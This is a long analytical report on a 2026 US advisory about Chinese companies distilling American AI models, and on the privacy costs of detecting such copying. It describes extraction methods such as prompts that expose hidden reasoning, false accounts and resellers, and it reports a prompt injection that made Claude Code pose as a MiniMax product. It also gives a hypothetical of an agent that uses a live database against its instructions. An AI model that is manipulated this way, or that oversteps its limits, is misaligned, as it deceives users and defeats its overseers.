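The second piece of advice is the most unusual for a government to give. SecureWorld says the suggested changes include shallower reasoning, a different but correct line of reasoning, and variations in style. The provider would not tell the suspected copier about the changes, but would tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any that affected them.

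The agencies' own findings suggest that this would be hard to keep secret, because they report that the Chinese companies run sophisticated quality checks to detect such defences. A simple check would use 500 problems with known answers. If the model normally solves 80% of them, chance variation in the score has a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points.

A fall to 70% would be a drop of more than five standard deviations, so a copier would almost certainly notice it. Changing only the style of the answers would not affect the score, but in Jiang's experiments, rewording answers did little to make them less useful as training data. A provider could use the subtler methods that researchers have proposed, though no government or company has published results from using them against a real campaign.

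### The dates do not fit

The agencies say that DeepSeek took data from its 12 listed models between late 2024 and mid-2025, to train R1 and V3. Several of those models came out too late for that:

| American model | Public release | Next DeepSeek release in the R1 or V3 series |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | V3 update, 24 March 2025 |
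| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1 update, 28 May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, 1 December 2025 |

When DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025, the only models on the list that were already out belonged to the GPT-4 family. The May update could also have been trained on outputs from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and perhaps the Gemini previews, but hardly on those from Claude Sonnet 4, which had been released six days earlier. DeepSeek then moved R1's reasoning into V3.1, so no version of R1 can have been trained on outputs from Grok 4, GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

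The list makes more sense if "V3" includes V3.1 and V3.2. August could arguably count as mid-2025, but 29 September, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released, is too late. DeepSeek released an experimental version of V3.2 that same day, so the December version is the first that could plausibly have used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agencies most likely described a longer campaign and gave the wrong end date.

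DeepSeek could still have distilled GPT-4o in 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a year later. But the advisory is weaker evidence about R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous, than its long list suggests. The agencies did not publish request counts by model or dates for individual requests, so readers can't correct the mistake themselves.

Other entries also look careless. OpenAI has never released models called "GPT-4 Mini" or "GPT-4 Nano", and the agencies may have meant GPT-4.1 mini and nano. Moonshot's 18 entries list one model twice, as Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and by its nickname, Nano Banana. They also include gpt-oss-20b, an open model whose licence lets anyone train on its outputs. MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, before Gemini 3 Pro existed, so any data from Gemini 3 Pro must have gone into a later version.

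StepFun's list fits the agencies' timeline better. The newest model on it is GPT-5.2, which the US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), dates to December 2025, well within that period.

### The $5.6 million figure

The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. DeepSeek calculated the figure by multiplying V3's 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Its technical report said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, so DeepSeek did not present it as the whole cost of building the model, although some people misread it that way.

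Adding the price of the data would barely change the figure. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens of GPT-4o output, so five billion tokens would have cost about $50,000, less than 1% of $5.6 million. The agencies may instead mean what American developers spent on creating the capabilities, which was far more. That would be a reasonable point about who paid for the research, but the agencies don't estimate the amount.

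### What the agencies add

Much of the advisory repeats what developers had already published. Anthropic had reported in February that MiniMax moved its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours, and that operators asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer. Anthropic has also publicly accused five of the six companies, all except StepFun. Xiaomi and SenseTime appear in Anthropic's September report but are not among the agencies' six.

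The agencies mainly add breadth. Google named no company in its February report, whereas the agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax all distilled Gemini. They also describe parts of the operation that no single provider could easily see, such as the central routing software and the internal quality checks. The NSA is an author, so some of these details may well come from intelligence gathered inside the companies, although providers could have inferred some of them by combining their records.

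The agencies also report a smaller new detail. MiniMax used prompt injection, which means inserting instructions into the text a model reads, to make Claude Code respond as though it were a MiniMax product. The agencies present this as a trick, but it could also have had a mundane purpose, because a company that passes off Claude's answers as its own needs Claude to identify itself as that company's product.

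The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but they give vaguer quantities than Anthropic does. Their figure of "billions of tokens" for six companies is also far below the 150 to 400 billion that Lambert estimated for Moonshot and MiniMax alone. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens before fine-tuning it, so five billion distilled tokens, for example, would be about 0.03% of that. This percentage understates the value of distilled tokens, since a model learns much more from a good reasoning example than from a random web page. Still, we cannot tell from the number of requests whether distillation mattered more than the companies' own research, engineers and chips.

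CAISI tested GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, and found that its overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, a model about six months older. This helps show how far behind Z.AI was, but not how it developed the model.

### Who tells whom

Federal law does not require developers to report distillation campaigns, so they decide for themselves what to tell the government. Anthropic says it shares indicators with the authorities, and OpenAI wrote to a House committee about DeepSeek.

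The agencies publicly give developers general advice, which is more useful to a small company than to Anthropic. The April memorandum also included a promise to share intelligence with developers, according to The Next Web, but how much they have received is unknown. Agencies classify much of what they collect abroad, and can share it only with people who have security clearance unless they first remove anything that would reveal the source. If this removes the date and context of a network address, a developer may have too little information to act on it.

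SecureWorld notes that the agencies called for competitors to share intelligence but did not say who should run the wider exchange or what legal protection the companies would need. The Frontier Model Forum's director had asked Congress for guidance on that issue three months earlier.

Congress has collected its own evidence. In a joint report published on 20 November after seven months of work, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on competition with China concluded that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. But they mainly investigated why American companies use Chinese models. They obtained documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the Cursor coding tool, none of which can see how DeepSeek trained R1.

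The committees' information on distillation therefore came largely from AI developers and federal agencies, and included the September advisory. Their conclusion should not count as separate confirmation of that advisory. The committees also received classified briefings and attached a classified annex, so the government may have stronger evidence than it has published.

The State Department's cable is the clearest example of sharing with foreign governments. Diplomats can use it to argue against Chinese models or in favour of sanctions. It would not help a Japanese or German cloud company find a copier, because that would require addresses, prompt templates and dates.

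### Bills, sanctions and chip rules

Everything the agencies ask of developers is voluntary. The measures that would add compulsion or penalties had got this far by late 2026:

| Measure | What it would do | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Require the government to assess extraction attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and authorise sanctions | A House committee advanced it on 22 April. It was not law in mid-November |
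| Entity List | Require American suppliers to get a licence before exporting to a listed company | No listing over distillation by mid-October |
| Treasury sanctions | Freeze a company's American assets and bar Americans from dealing with it | Threatened |
| Commerce Department chip rule | Restrict sales of AI chips to certain data centres abroad | Issued in November as an interim final rule |

Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) explains the bill's provisions. The sponsors introduced the bill in April, and on 15 November Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it, on its own or as part of a larger bill, before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

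A public list would force the government to name companies. The list would be fairer if a company could see the evidence against it and challenge its listing, especially since the September advisory got basic dates wrong.

Officials already have the power to penalise the companies. Another article in Just Security proposes escalating steps that would use established tools such as the Entity List and emergency economic sanctions. Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government had listed no company over distillation by 15 October. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened to sanction Chinese companies whose distillation amounts to intellectual property theft, according to the television station KEYT.

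Putting a company on the Entity List might not stop the copying by itself. Zhipu was already on it, for other reasons, when it ran the campaign that Anthropic detected in June and July 2026. The list controls exports of goods, software and technology, and the Commerce Department has generally not treated the use of software over the internet as an export. Listing makes it harder for a company to buy American chips, but a licence requirement is unlikely to deter one that reaches Claude through a reseller with false accounts.

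Treasury sanctions would put more pressure on the developers themselves. American companies can owe civil penalties for dealing with a sanctioned company even if they did not know who the customer was. A developer could therefore be liable for unknowingly selling answers to a sanctioned company through a proxy, which would give it a strong reason to check identities and find out who is behind each reseller. But sanctions on Alibaba would affect far more than AI, because it is also one of the world's largest online retailers. That may be one reason the government has been slow to go beyond threats.

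The chip rule restricts sales of AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). It would make it harder for a Chinese company to rent restricted chips abroad, which is close to what Kratsios accused Moonshot of doing. In *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the think tank IAPS had asked for policy that connected distillation with access to chips.

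Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that distillation could undercut the chip controls by giving Chinese developers capabilities that would otherwise take more computing to build. Those developers still need chips to train models on the copied answers, so the controls can also limit distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to at least 12 if it loses all its overseas computing. If that is accurate, computing is at least as much of a "critical core" for Moonshot as Claude's answers are.

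Stricter API controls would also leave open other ways of copying models. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes the purchase of other people's conversations with models as a much more elusive problem than direct attacks. SenseTime obtained Claude's answers this way, and the House committees found that American firms were helping to supply data that trains Chinese models. Account bans and identity checks at sign-up would not stop a data vendor from selling transcripts it had already collected.

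### China's response

Chinese officials have rejected the accusations each time. The embassy in Washington called the April claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. After the September advisory, embassy spokesman Liu Chang called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). None of the six companies replied to requests for comment on the advisory.

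China's Ministry of Commerce replied to the accusation against Moonshot, in a statement translated by CSET, while the United States was threatening investigations and sanctions. The ministry denied the accusation and said that distillation is common in both countries. Both statements could be true if Chinese companies distilled only their own models or each other's, but that is hard to believe of all six, given the evidence from several American developers. By 18 September, China was warning of countermeasures if the United States tried to restrict Chinese models, according to Martindale.

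A centre at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai sees the American measures as a sign of unease about China's progress, especially in open models, and says a technical dispute has become political. Kratsios accused Moonshot within a week of K3's release. That timing fits the centre's explanation, but a government would also most want to warn people about how a model was made when the model is new.

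### Other countries

It is unclear whether any other government has a comparable arrangement for distillation. The agencies wanted allied nations to take part in sharing, but no foreign agency co-wrote the September advisory. British, Canadian and Australian agencies have often co-signed American advisories about Chinese hacking. They may have doubted the evidence this time, or they may have little to contribute, because nearly all of the models concerned belong to American companies.

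The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models in cooperation with their developers, and the institute and developers could share warnings about extraction techniques through that relationship. Its published work mostly covers what models can do and how well their safeguards work, rather than who is copying them.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models against cyberattacks and theft, and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. Collecting millions of a model's answers through false accounts would not normally meet that definition, so a developer could face a very large copying campaign in Europe without having to report it.

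## What detection costs ordinary users

A developer has to monitor all its customers to find a few copiers. Some of this monitoring uses only account records, but some uses the text of prompts, which can contain medical notes, source code or unpublished manuscripts.

### Which signals need the text

| Signal | What the provider has to keep |
|---|---|
| Many accounts behind one payment card | Billing records |
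| Accounts that take turns | The start and end time of each request |
| A new account at its limit from the first day | Token counts |
| A prompt that tries to expose hidden reasoning | Nothing, if a classifier reads the prompt as it arrives |
| One template arriving from hundreds of accounts | The text, or codes calculated from it |
| Past use of a newly discovered trick | The original text |

Metadata can show that one operator runs 300 accounts, but it rarely shows whether that operator is training a model or reselling homework help. It also reveals little when each account sends only a few prompts, as in the July campaign that OpenAI recognised from the text. Collecting metadata also intrudes on users' privacy, because a record of addresses and times can show where people work and when they sleep.

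A provider can compare prompts without keeping them in readable form. For certain Gemini models, Google creates "anonymized shingles", according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. A shingle is usually a short run of consecutive words. A 100-word prompt contains 98 three-word shingles. Changing one word in the middle alters only three of them, so the two versions share 95 of their 101 distinct shingles, or 94%.

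Google does not explain how it makes the shingles anonymous. If it replaced each one with a simple hash, it could still match templates, but anyone who had the hashes could check a guessed phrase against them, such as a patient's name followed by a diagnosis.

### How long providers keep prompts

| Service | Normal storage of prompts and answers | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it, or to protect OpenAI's services or other people from harm |
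| Anthropic's API | Up to 30 days | Up to two years for flagged text, and seven years for the classifiers' scores |
| Google's Gemini API | 55 days | |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Only prompts that need investigation, for up to 90 days | None for customers with a negotiated master agreement |
| Google Cloud, Claude Fable and Mythos and newer GPT models | Up to 30 days | None for some approved projects |

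The periods for the first three services come from OpenAI, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* and Google's *Additional usage policies*. Google began logging the prompts of paying Gemini API customers only in December 2024, as Willison noted at the time in *Preview*. Google told those customers that such logging was standard practice in the industry.

A thirty-day retention period is short compared with some copying campaigns. A provider that first noticed a three-month campaign on its last day would have text from only the final month, plus anything its classifiers had already flagged.

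The two-year exception can also apply to honest customers. Anthropic's usage policy prohibits unauthorised distillation, so if a classifier mistakes a company's prompts for copying, Anthropic may keep them for two years.

People can read some of the stored text. At Google, authorised employees may assess prompts and answers that automated systems flag. For its most capable models, Anthropic lets a small group of approved reviewers read flagged conversations and records every access in a log they cannot change, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. These controls protect customers against curious employees, but reviewers who follow the rules will still read some innocent customers' prompts.

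### What zero data retention leaves out

Hospitals, banks and law firms often want zero data retention, under which the provider stores no prompts or answers after replying. OpenAI and Anthropic offer it only to customers they approve, and with exceptions. OpenAI, for example, still keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, as well as data from several features, including its batch service, which handles large numbers of requests at a discount. A copier who used the batch service because it was the cheapest way to collect answers would therefore leave stored text behind.

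OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention for a particular model and customer after giving written notice. Under one replacement arrangement, its staff may read text that classifiers flag. Under another, OpenAI stores encrypted text that no one reviews unless the law requires it.

Anthropic's exceptions cover legal duties and combating misuse. It also keeps the results of its safety classifiers for zero-retention customers. A provider could learn a lot about copying from such results. Suppose a classifier for prompts that demand step-by-step reasoning flags 2% of a typical customer's requests but 60% of one customer's. The provider can see that difference without keeping any prompts. It still has the customer's billing records, network addresses, token counts and request times, and it can block an extraction attempt as it arrives.

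If a provider discovers a new extraction trick, it can't search a zero-retention customer's past prompts for it. It also can't check whether the customer sent one template 400 times unless it kept some code for each prompt. OpenAI's older safety systems for these customers judged every interaction separately, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

Copiers probably gain little from this gap, because an account with a false name would have trouble getting approval. A more likely problem is an approved company whose own users include a copier. OpenAI asks developers to include a code for each end user, called a safety identifier, in their requests. OpenAI can then act against one user without cutting off the whole company, but the code also lets it follow that person's activity over time.

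### Storage under the customer's control

In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days on its Mythos-class models, which include Fable, even for customers who otherwise have zero data retention. It cited cyberattacks and espionage, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. That reasoning applies equally well to copying, but Anthropic did not list detecting copiers as a reason, so it would be unfair to attribute the whole burden of retention to fighting distillation.

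Many businesses refused these terms. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing their data would violate privacy rules, including the EU's. That probably overstates how strict the EU's rules are, since they allow a supplier to store personal data for a good reason and under a suitable contract. The firms' promises to their own clients may have been a bigger obstacle.

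Both companies then designed systems that look for patterns in data the customer controls:

| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | The customer's own systems, or OpenAI's with keys the customer controls | The customer's cloud account |
| Who analyses it | Automated systems | Automated systems |
| Who learns of an alert | The customer in full, and OpenAI by category and severity | The customer |

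The second column follows Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. A system that alerts the customer works well when a thief has stolen a bank's password, because the bank wants to know. It works less well against distillation, because a customer copying Claude would receive the alert about its own activity. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer also has to employ people to review the alerts.

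A provider's software has to read users' text to analyse it, even when the provider's employees can't see that text. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* makes this point and notes that neither company had published an independent audit of its design. OpenAI has since released a technical white paper, but a company's own description can't replace an independent audit. Ordinary ChatGPT users get none of these protections, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

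### Identity checks

In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring organisations to show a government-issued identity document before using some advanced models. Each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, so an operator who wanted 1,000 verified organisations at once would need 1,000 documents. Anthropic may ask suspected resellers for proof of identity. Google's published steps for handling a suspicious Gemini API project do not include an identity check.

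An honest developer may find the identity check a minor nuisance, or may be unable to pass it because OpenAI does not accept documents from their country. The provider or its contractor also ends up holding many identity documents, which are a target for thieves.

### Why a good detector flags many innocent accounts

The rarity of copiers matters even more when a provider bans whole accounts than when it blocks single requests. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 20,000 are hostile, and a detector that catches 95% of the hostile ones. It flags 19,000 of them. The other 9,980,000 accounts are innocent, and a false-positive rate of 0.1% per account adds 9,980 of those. The innocent share of all flagged accounts is

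9,980 / (19,000 + 9,980) = 34%.

This share changes quickly with the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate per account | Innocent accounts flagged | Innocent share of flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 998 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 9,980 | 34% |
| 1% | 99,800 | 84% |

To bring the innocent share down to 1%, the provider would need a false-positive rate of about 0.002%, or one account in 52,000.

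Anthropic's published rate of less than 0.1% is probably per request, which changes the result. If an honest customer sends 100 requests and each has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5%.

A provider that banned accounts after a single alarm would ban about 950,000 innocent customers. Requiring five alarms in 100 requests would reduce the expected number to less than one.

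The second figure is far too optimistic, because it is calculated as if false alarms were independent of each other. A company that sends the same template all day may trigger the same false alarm every time. A rate of 0.1% could mean that every customer loses an occasional request, or that one customer in 1,000 loses nearly all of its requests. A provider that wants to reassure its customers should therefore also publish the rate per account.

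A second check can remove many of the mistakes. Anthropic uses this approach against jailbreaks, with a classifier that needs little compute screening everything and a more accurate one examining only what the first has flagged. In the example, suppose the first stage wrongly flags 1% of innocent accounts, and the second clears 99% of those while keeping 95% of the hostile accounts flagged by the first. The provider then flags 18,050 hostile accounts and 998 innocent ones, so only 5% of the flagged accounts are innocent. This works only if the second stage doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes, so it should use different evidence. For example, if the first stage checks the text, the second could check payment records.

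People can do the second check, but spending 15 minutes on each of the 28,980 accounts flagged at the 0.1% rate would take 7,245 hours, or about a year's work for four people.

### Bans and appeals

According to 许 in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, Anthropic has acted against some accounts less than two hours after their attacks began. Acting quickly limits what a copier can collect but leaves less time to discover a mistake. An honest company might lose access to the model its product depends on before anyone asks how it was using the model.

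Google's policy for the Gemini API is gentler. Google may first email the customer, then limit or pause access, and close the account only as a last resort. Closure can be severe, because the customer may also lose access to Google's other services.

OpenAI reverses an enforcement action if an appeal succeeds. But a customer accused of copying has to show what it did with the model's answers, and may not know which of its prompts looked suspicious. The provider has a reason not to tell it, since copiers can also appeal and could use the information to avoid detection.

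Zero data retention makes an appeal even harder, because the provider has no stored text to review and the customer must supply the prompts. A law firm might have to choose between defending its account and keeping its clients' documents confidential.

The number of bans a provider reverses would give a lower bound on the number of mistaken bans, because some honest customers will move to a competitor without appealing.

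### Charges and broken software

Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has charged for requests blocked by safeguards with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. 许 reports that Anthropic aims to make repeated extraction attempts expensive and acknowledges the effect on legitimate users. Accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning also face tighter usage limits.

Wrongly flagged requests usually add little to a user's bill. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a coding agent that sends 500 requests a day at 50 cents each would waste about $7.50 a month. The developer using the agent would lose more if a false positive stopped it at midnight and it did no more work until morning.

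Preserved thinking, Anthropic's rule against editing the conversation that produced the model's reasoning, affects more people. Agents on long tasks accumulate more text than the model can handle, so many developers' programs replace older messages with a summary. That edit now causes an error. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, inserting a reminder or changing the model's tools partway through a task can also cause an error.

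Developers can switch to Anthropic's own summarising feature, or ask the API to drop the affected reasoning and carry on. Dropping it can significantly increase the number of output tokens the customer pays for. At first the rule applied only to accounts opened on or after 31 August, where Anthropic saw the most abuse, but on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 it applies to all accounts.

Some customers also benefit. On several recent models, only the account that created a piece of reasoning, or a linked account, can use it, so if someone leaks a transcript, a stranger can't use the API to uncover private information in the reasoning.

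### Losing sight of the model's reasoning

O'Shei objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need them to check automated work. Suppose an agent is told to test a program without touching live data. If its reasoning includes "the test database is empty, so I'll use the real one", a customer who can read that has a chance to stop the agent. A summary might leave the sentence out. O'Shei accepts that reasoning traces are not fully reliable, but argues that they often contain the first sign of trouble.

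Customers can still limit what an agent may do and record its actions. These measures protect against a deleted database better than reading the agent's reasoning does, but they are less useful for working out why the agent went wrong.

Anthropic has measured the effect of hiding a model's reasoning. 许 reports that a student model trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. That 8.6-point difference is worth protecting. But the student trained on summaries still did well, and we can't tell how much it gained from them without knowing its score before training. Hiding the reasoning denies all customers the detailed trace and still lets a copier collect something useful.

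### Researchers who look like copiers

An outside researcher testing a model may send it 500 difficult problems, 20 times each, and ask for the working. That produces 10,000 answers with reasoning, as many as Jiang used to train a student model. The repetition suggests testing rather than copying, because a copier would usually prefer 10,000 different problems. Still, a maths benchmark set off Khilar's best text detector every time.

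Safety researchers find it even harder to avoid suspicion, because someone who tests whether a model leaks its hidden reasoning has to try to make it leak. In March 2024, before the current campaigns, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies for a safe harbour, a promise not to ban or sue people who test models in good faith. Companies would need some way to recognise good faith, and large universities will find it easier to prove than students working alone.

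Data retention also discourages testing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which measures models' ability to solve unfamiliar puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the foundation's private questions, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. If those questions leaked, developers could train models on them and the scores would mean little.

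Hidden reasoning closes off some research altogether. Interconnects recalls that prominent early work on reasoning models used Gemini's traces before Google hid them.

Secretly altered answers could do more damage, because a researcher might publish a low score without knowing that the provider had weakened the model. A provider could warn safety researchers, as the US agencies suggest, but it can warn only those it recognises. A specially approved test also may not measure what ordinary customers receive.

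### When an indicator identifies a person

A prompt template such as "mark this solution against the rubric" doesn't identify anyone, but a card number, email address or engineer's username does, and an IP address may. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that even a changing IP address can be personal data if the organisation holding it has a legal way to find out who used it.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to share such data with a rival to pursue its legitimate interests, provided it needs the data for that purpose and the person's rights do not outweigh those interests. Legitimate interests explicitly include network security and fraud prevention. A company could probably share a card number behind 200 fake accounts, but probably not the prompts those accounts sent, especially if a reseller was passing on strangers' requests.

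Coding the data may help, because in September 2025 the same court ruled that coded data can be personal for the sender but not for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify anyone. Developer B might therefore receive a coded card number without receiving personal data. But once the code matches one of B's own customers, B knows whose card it is.

B would then normally have to tell that customer where the information came from, usually within a month. The GDPR allows an exception where disclosure would seriously impair the purpose of the processing, and B would surely claim it during an investigation. B would find it harder to justify keeping the source secret for years.

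The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. In 2023 the court ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By analogy, if A labels a freelancer's account "high confidence" and B's software bans the freelancer because of that label, both companies might be responsible for the decision. This rule only protects individuals, so a company with the same complaint would have to rely on its contract.

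The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what some communications services may disclose voluntarily, but it is unclear whether the Act covers an AI company's API. If it does, a developer could give a list of account addresses to a rival more easily than to the FBI. The Act is stricter about the contents of messages, although a provider may disclose them when necessary to protect its rights or property. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act can override these limits for the indicators it covers. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises.

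A mistaken indicator can do more harm when it is shared with a government than with a rival developer. A rival can close an account, but a government might open an investigation, refuse a visa or put a company on a sanctions list. Agencies normally need a subpoena or a warrant to demand customer data, but they need neither when a developer shares it voluntarily. The customer may never learn that their data was shared.

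### Summaries that hide individual users

One way to study traffic without having employees read it is to let a model summarise it. Anthropic described such a system, Clio, in December 2024. It works in five steps:

1. Claude reads each conversation and writes a short description that leaves out identifying details.
2. Software groups similar descriptions.
3. Claude gives each group a title and a summary.
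4. Clio discards groups with too few users or conversations.
5. Claude checks the remaining summaries for private information.

An analyst might then see "requests for step-by-step data analysis, 40,000 conversations" without seeing anyone's sales figures. In a case close to the problem of detecting copiers, Clio found a network of accounts using similar prompts to write search-engine spam, although no single conversation looked like a violation.

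Clio needs text to summarise, and Anthropic excluded some zero-retention customers. It discards small groups, which protects people with unusual interests but also hides small copying campaigns. The summary of a copier's data-analysis prompts could look just like the summary of a retailer's. To ban anyone, the provider must also link the group back to particular accounts, and those customers then lose their anonymity. Clio cannot show which customers are innocent, though it can reduce the number of innocent people whose prompts an investigator reads.

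### Comparing lists without revealing them

Private set intersection lets two companies find the entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. In one version, each company turns its card numbers into ordinary numbers with a shared formula and then raises them to a secret power. The companies exchange the results, and each applies its own secret power to the other's list. The order of the two powers makes no difference, because

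(xᵃ)ᵇ = (xᵇ)ᵃ.

In a toy version, developer A holds entries 5 and 7 and has the secret exponent 3, while developer B holds entries 7 and 10 and has the secret exponent 5. Both keep only the remainder after dividing by 107.

| Entry | Held by | After the holder's power | After both powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A | 18 | 55 |
| 7 | A | 22 | 84 |
| 7 | B | 8 | 84 |
| 10 | B | 62 | 39 |

The two 84s show that both companies hold the same entry. A sees 62 but can't tell that it stands for 10 without B's secret. With numbers this small, anyone could try every power. Real systems make that impractical by using numbers hundreds of digits long, or an equivalent method.

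This solves part of the problem with coded card numbers, because no member needs a key that would let it decode the others' lists on its own. But a dishonest member could fill its own list with millions of guessed card numbers and see which ones matched. The companies would have to limit the size of each list and check where its entries came from.

The method also finds only exact matches. It works well for card numbers and stolen logins but poorly for prompt templates, because changing one word produces a completely different code. A match can be innocent, for example when both lists contain the address of a popular proxy service.

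### Is the intrusion proportionate?

Developers argue that ordinary customers lose little compared with the harm that copies without safeguards could do, which is the risk the Frontier Model Forum stresses. Anthropic says it never trains on business customers' data without permission and deletes most of it within 30 days, but needs to store some because the most sophisticated misuse is spread over many sessions and accounts. It also says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of copiers' traffic. That supports its claim to be serious, though a company might also give up those sales to protect a much larger business from cheap competitors.

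Critics reply that the underlying offence is often much less serious. Toner (2026) told the Senate that the campaigns breached the companies' terms of service, which makes them contractual violations. LawAI warns that if every such breach counts as theft, nothing limits what theft could cover. It considers the use of false identities and the evasion of access limits the more serious legal issue. On that view, a provider has a much stronger case for checking who is behind 5,000 fake accounts than for reading the prompts of a customer who used its real name.

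*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* objects that neither company has disclosed its precise criteria for what it treats as unsafe. It also warns that stored data can be stolen and that a court can demand it. In the New York Times' copyright case, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would normally have deleted, including ones users had erased. OpenAI said zero-retention customers were unaffected because it had never stored their data.

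Some detection measures are easier to justify than others. Using a classifier to block extraction prompts as they arrive intrudes very little on users, as does checking for shared payment cards. Keeping a hospital's prompts for a month in case they prove useful is much harder to justify if a less intrusive method would work nearly as well. Anthropic expected its June retention rule to "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", and by the autumn it was replacing the rule for eligible businesses with storage that those businesses controlled. If that system detects misuse as well as Anthropic says, Anthropic did not need to hold those customers' prompts itself.
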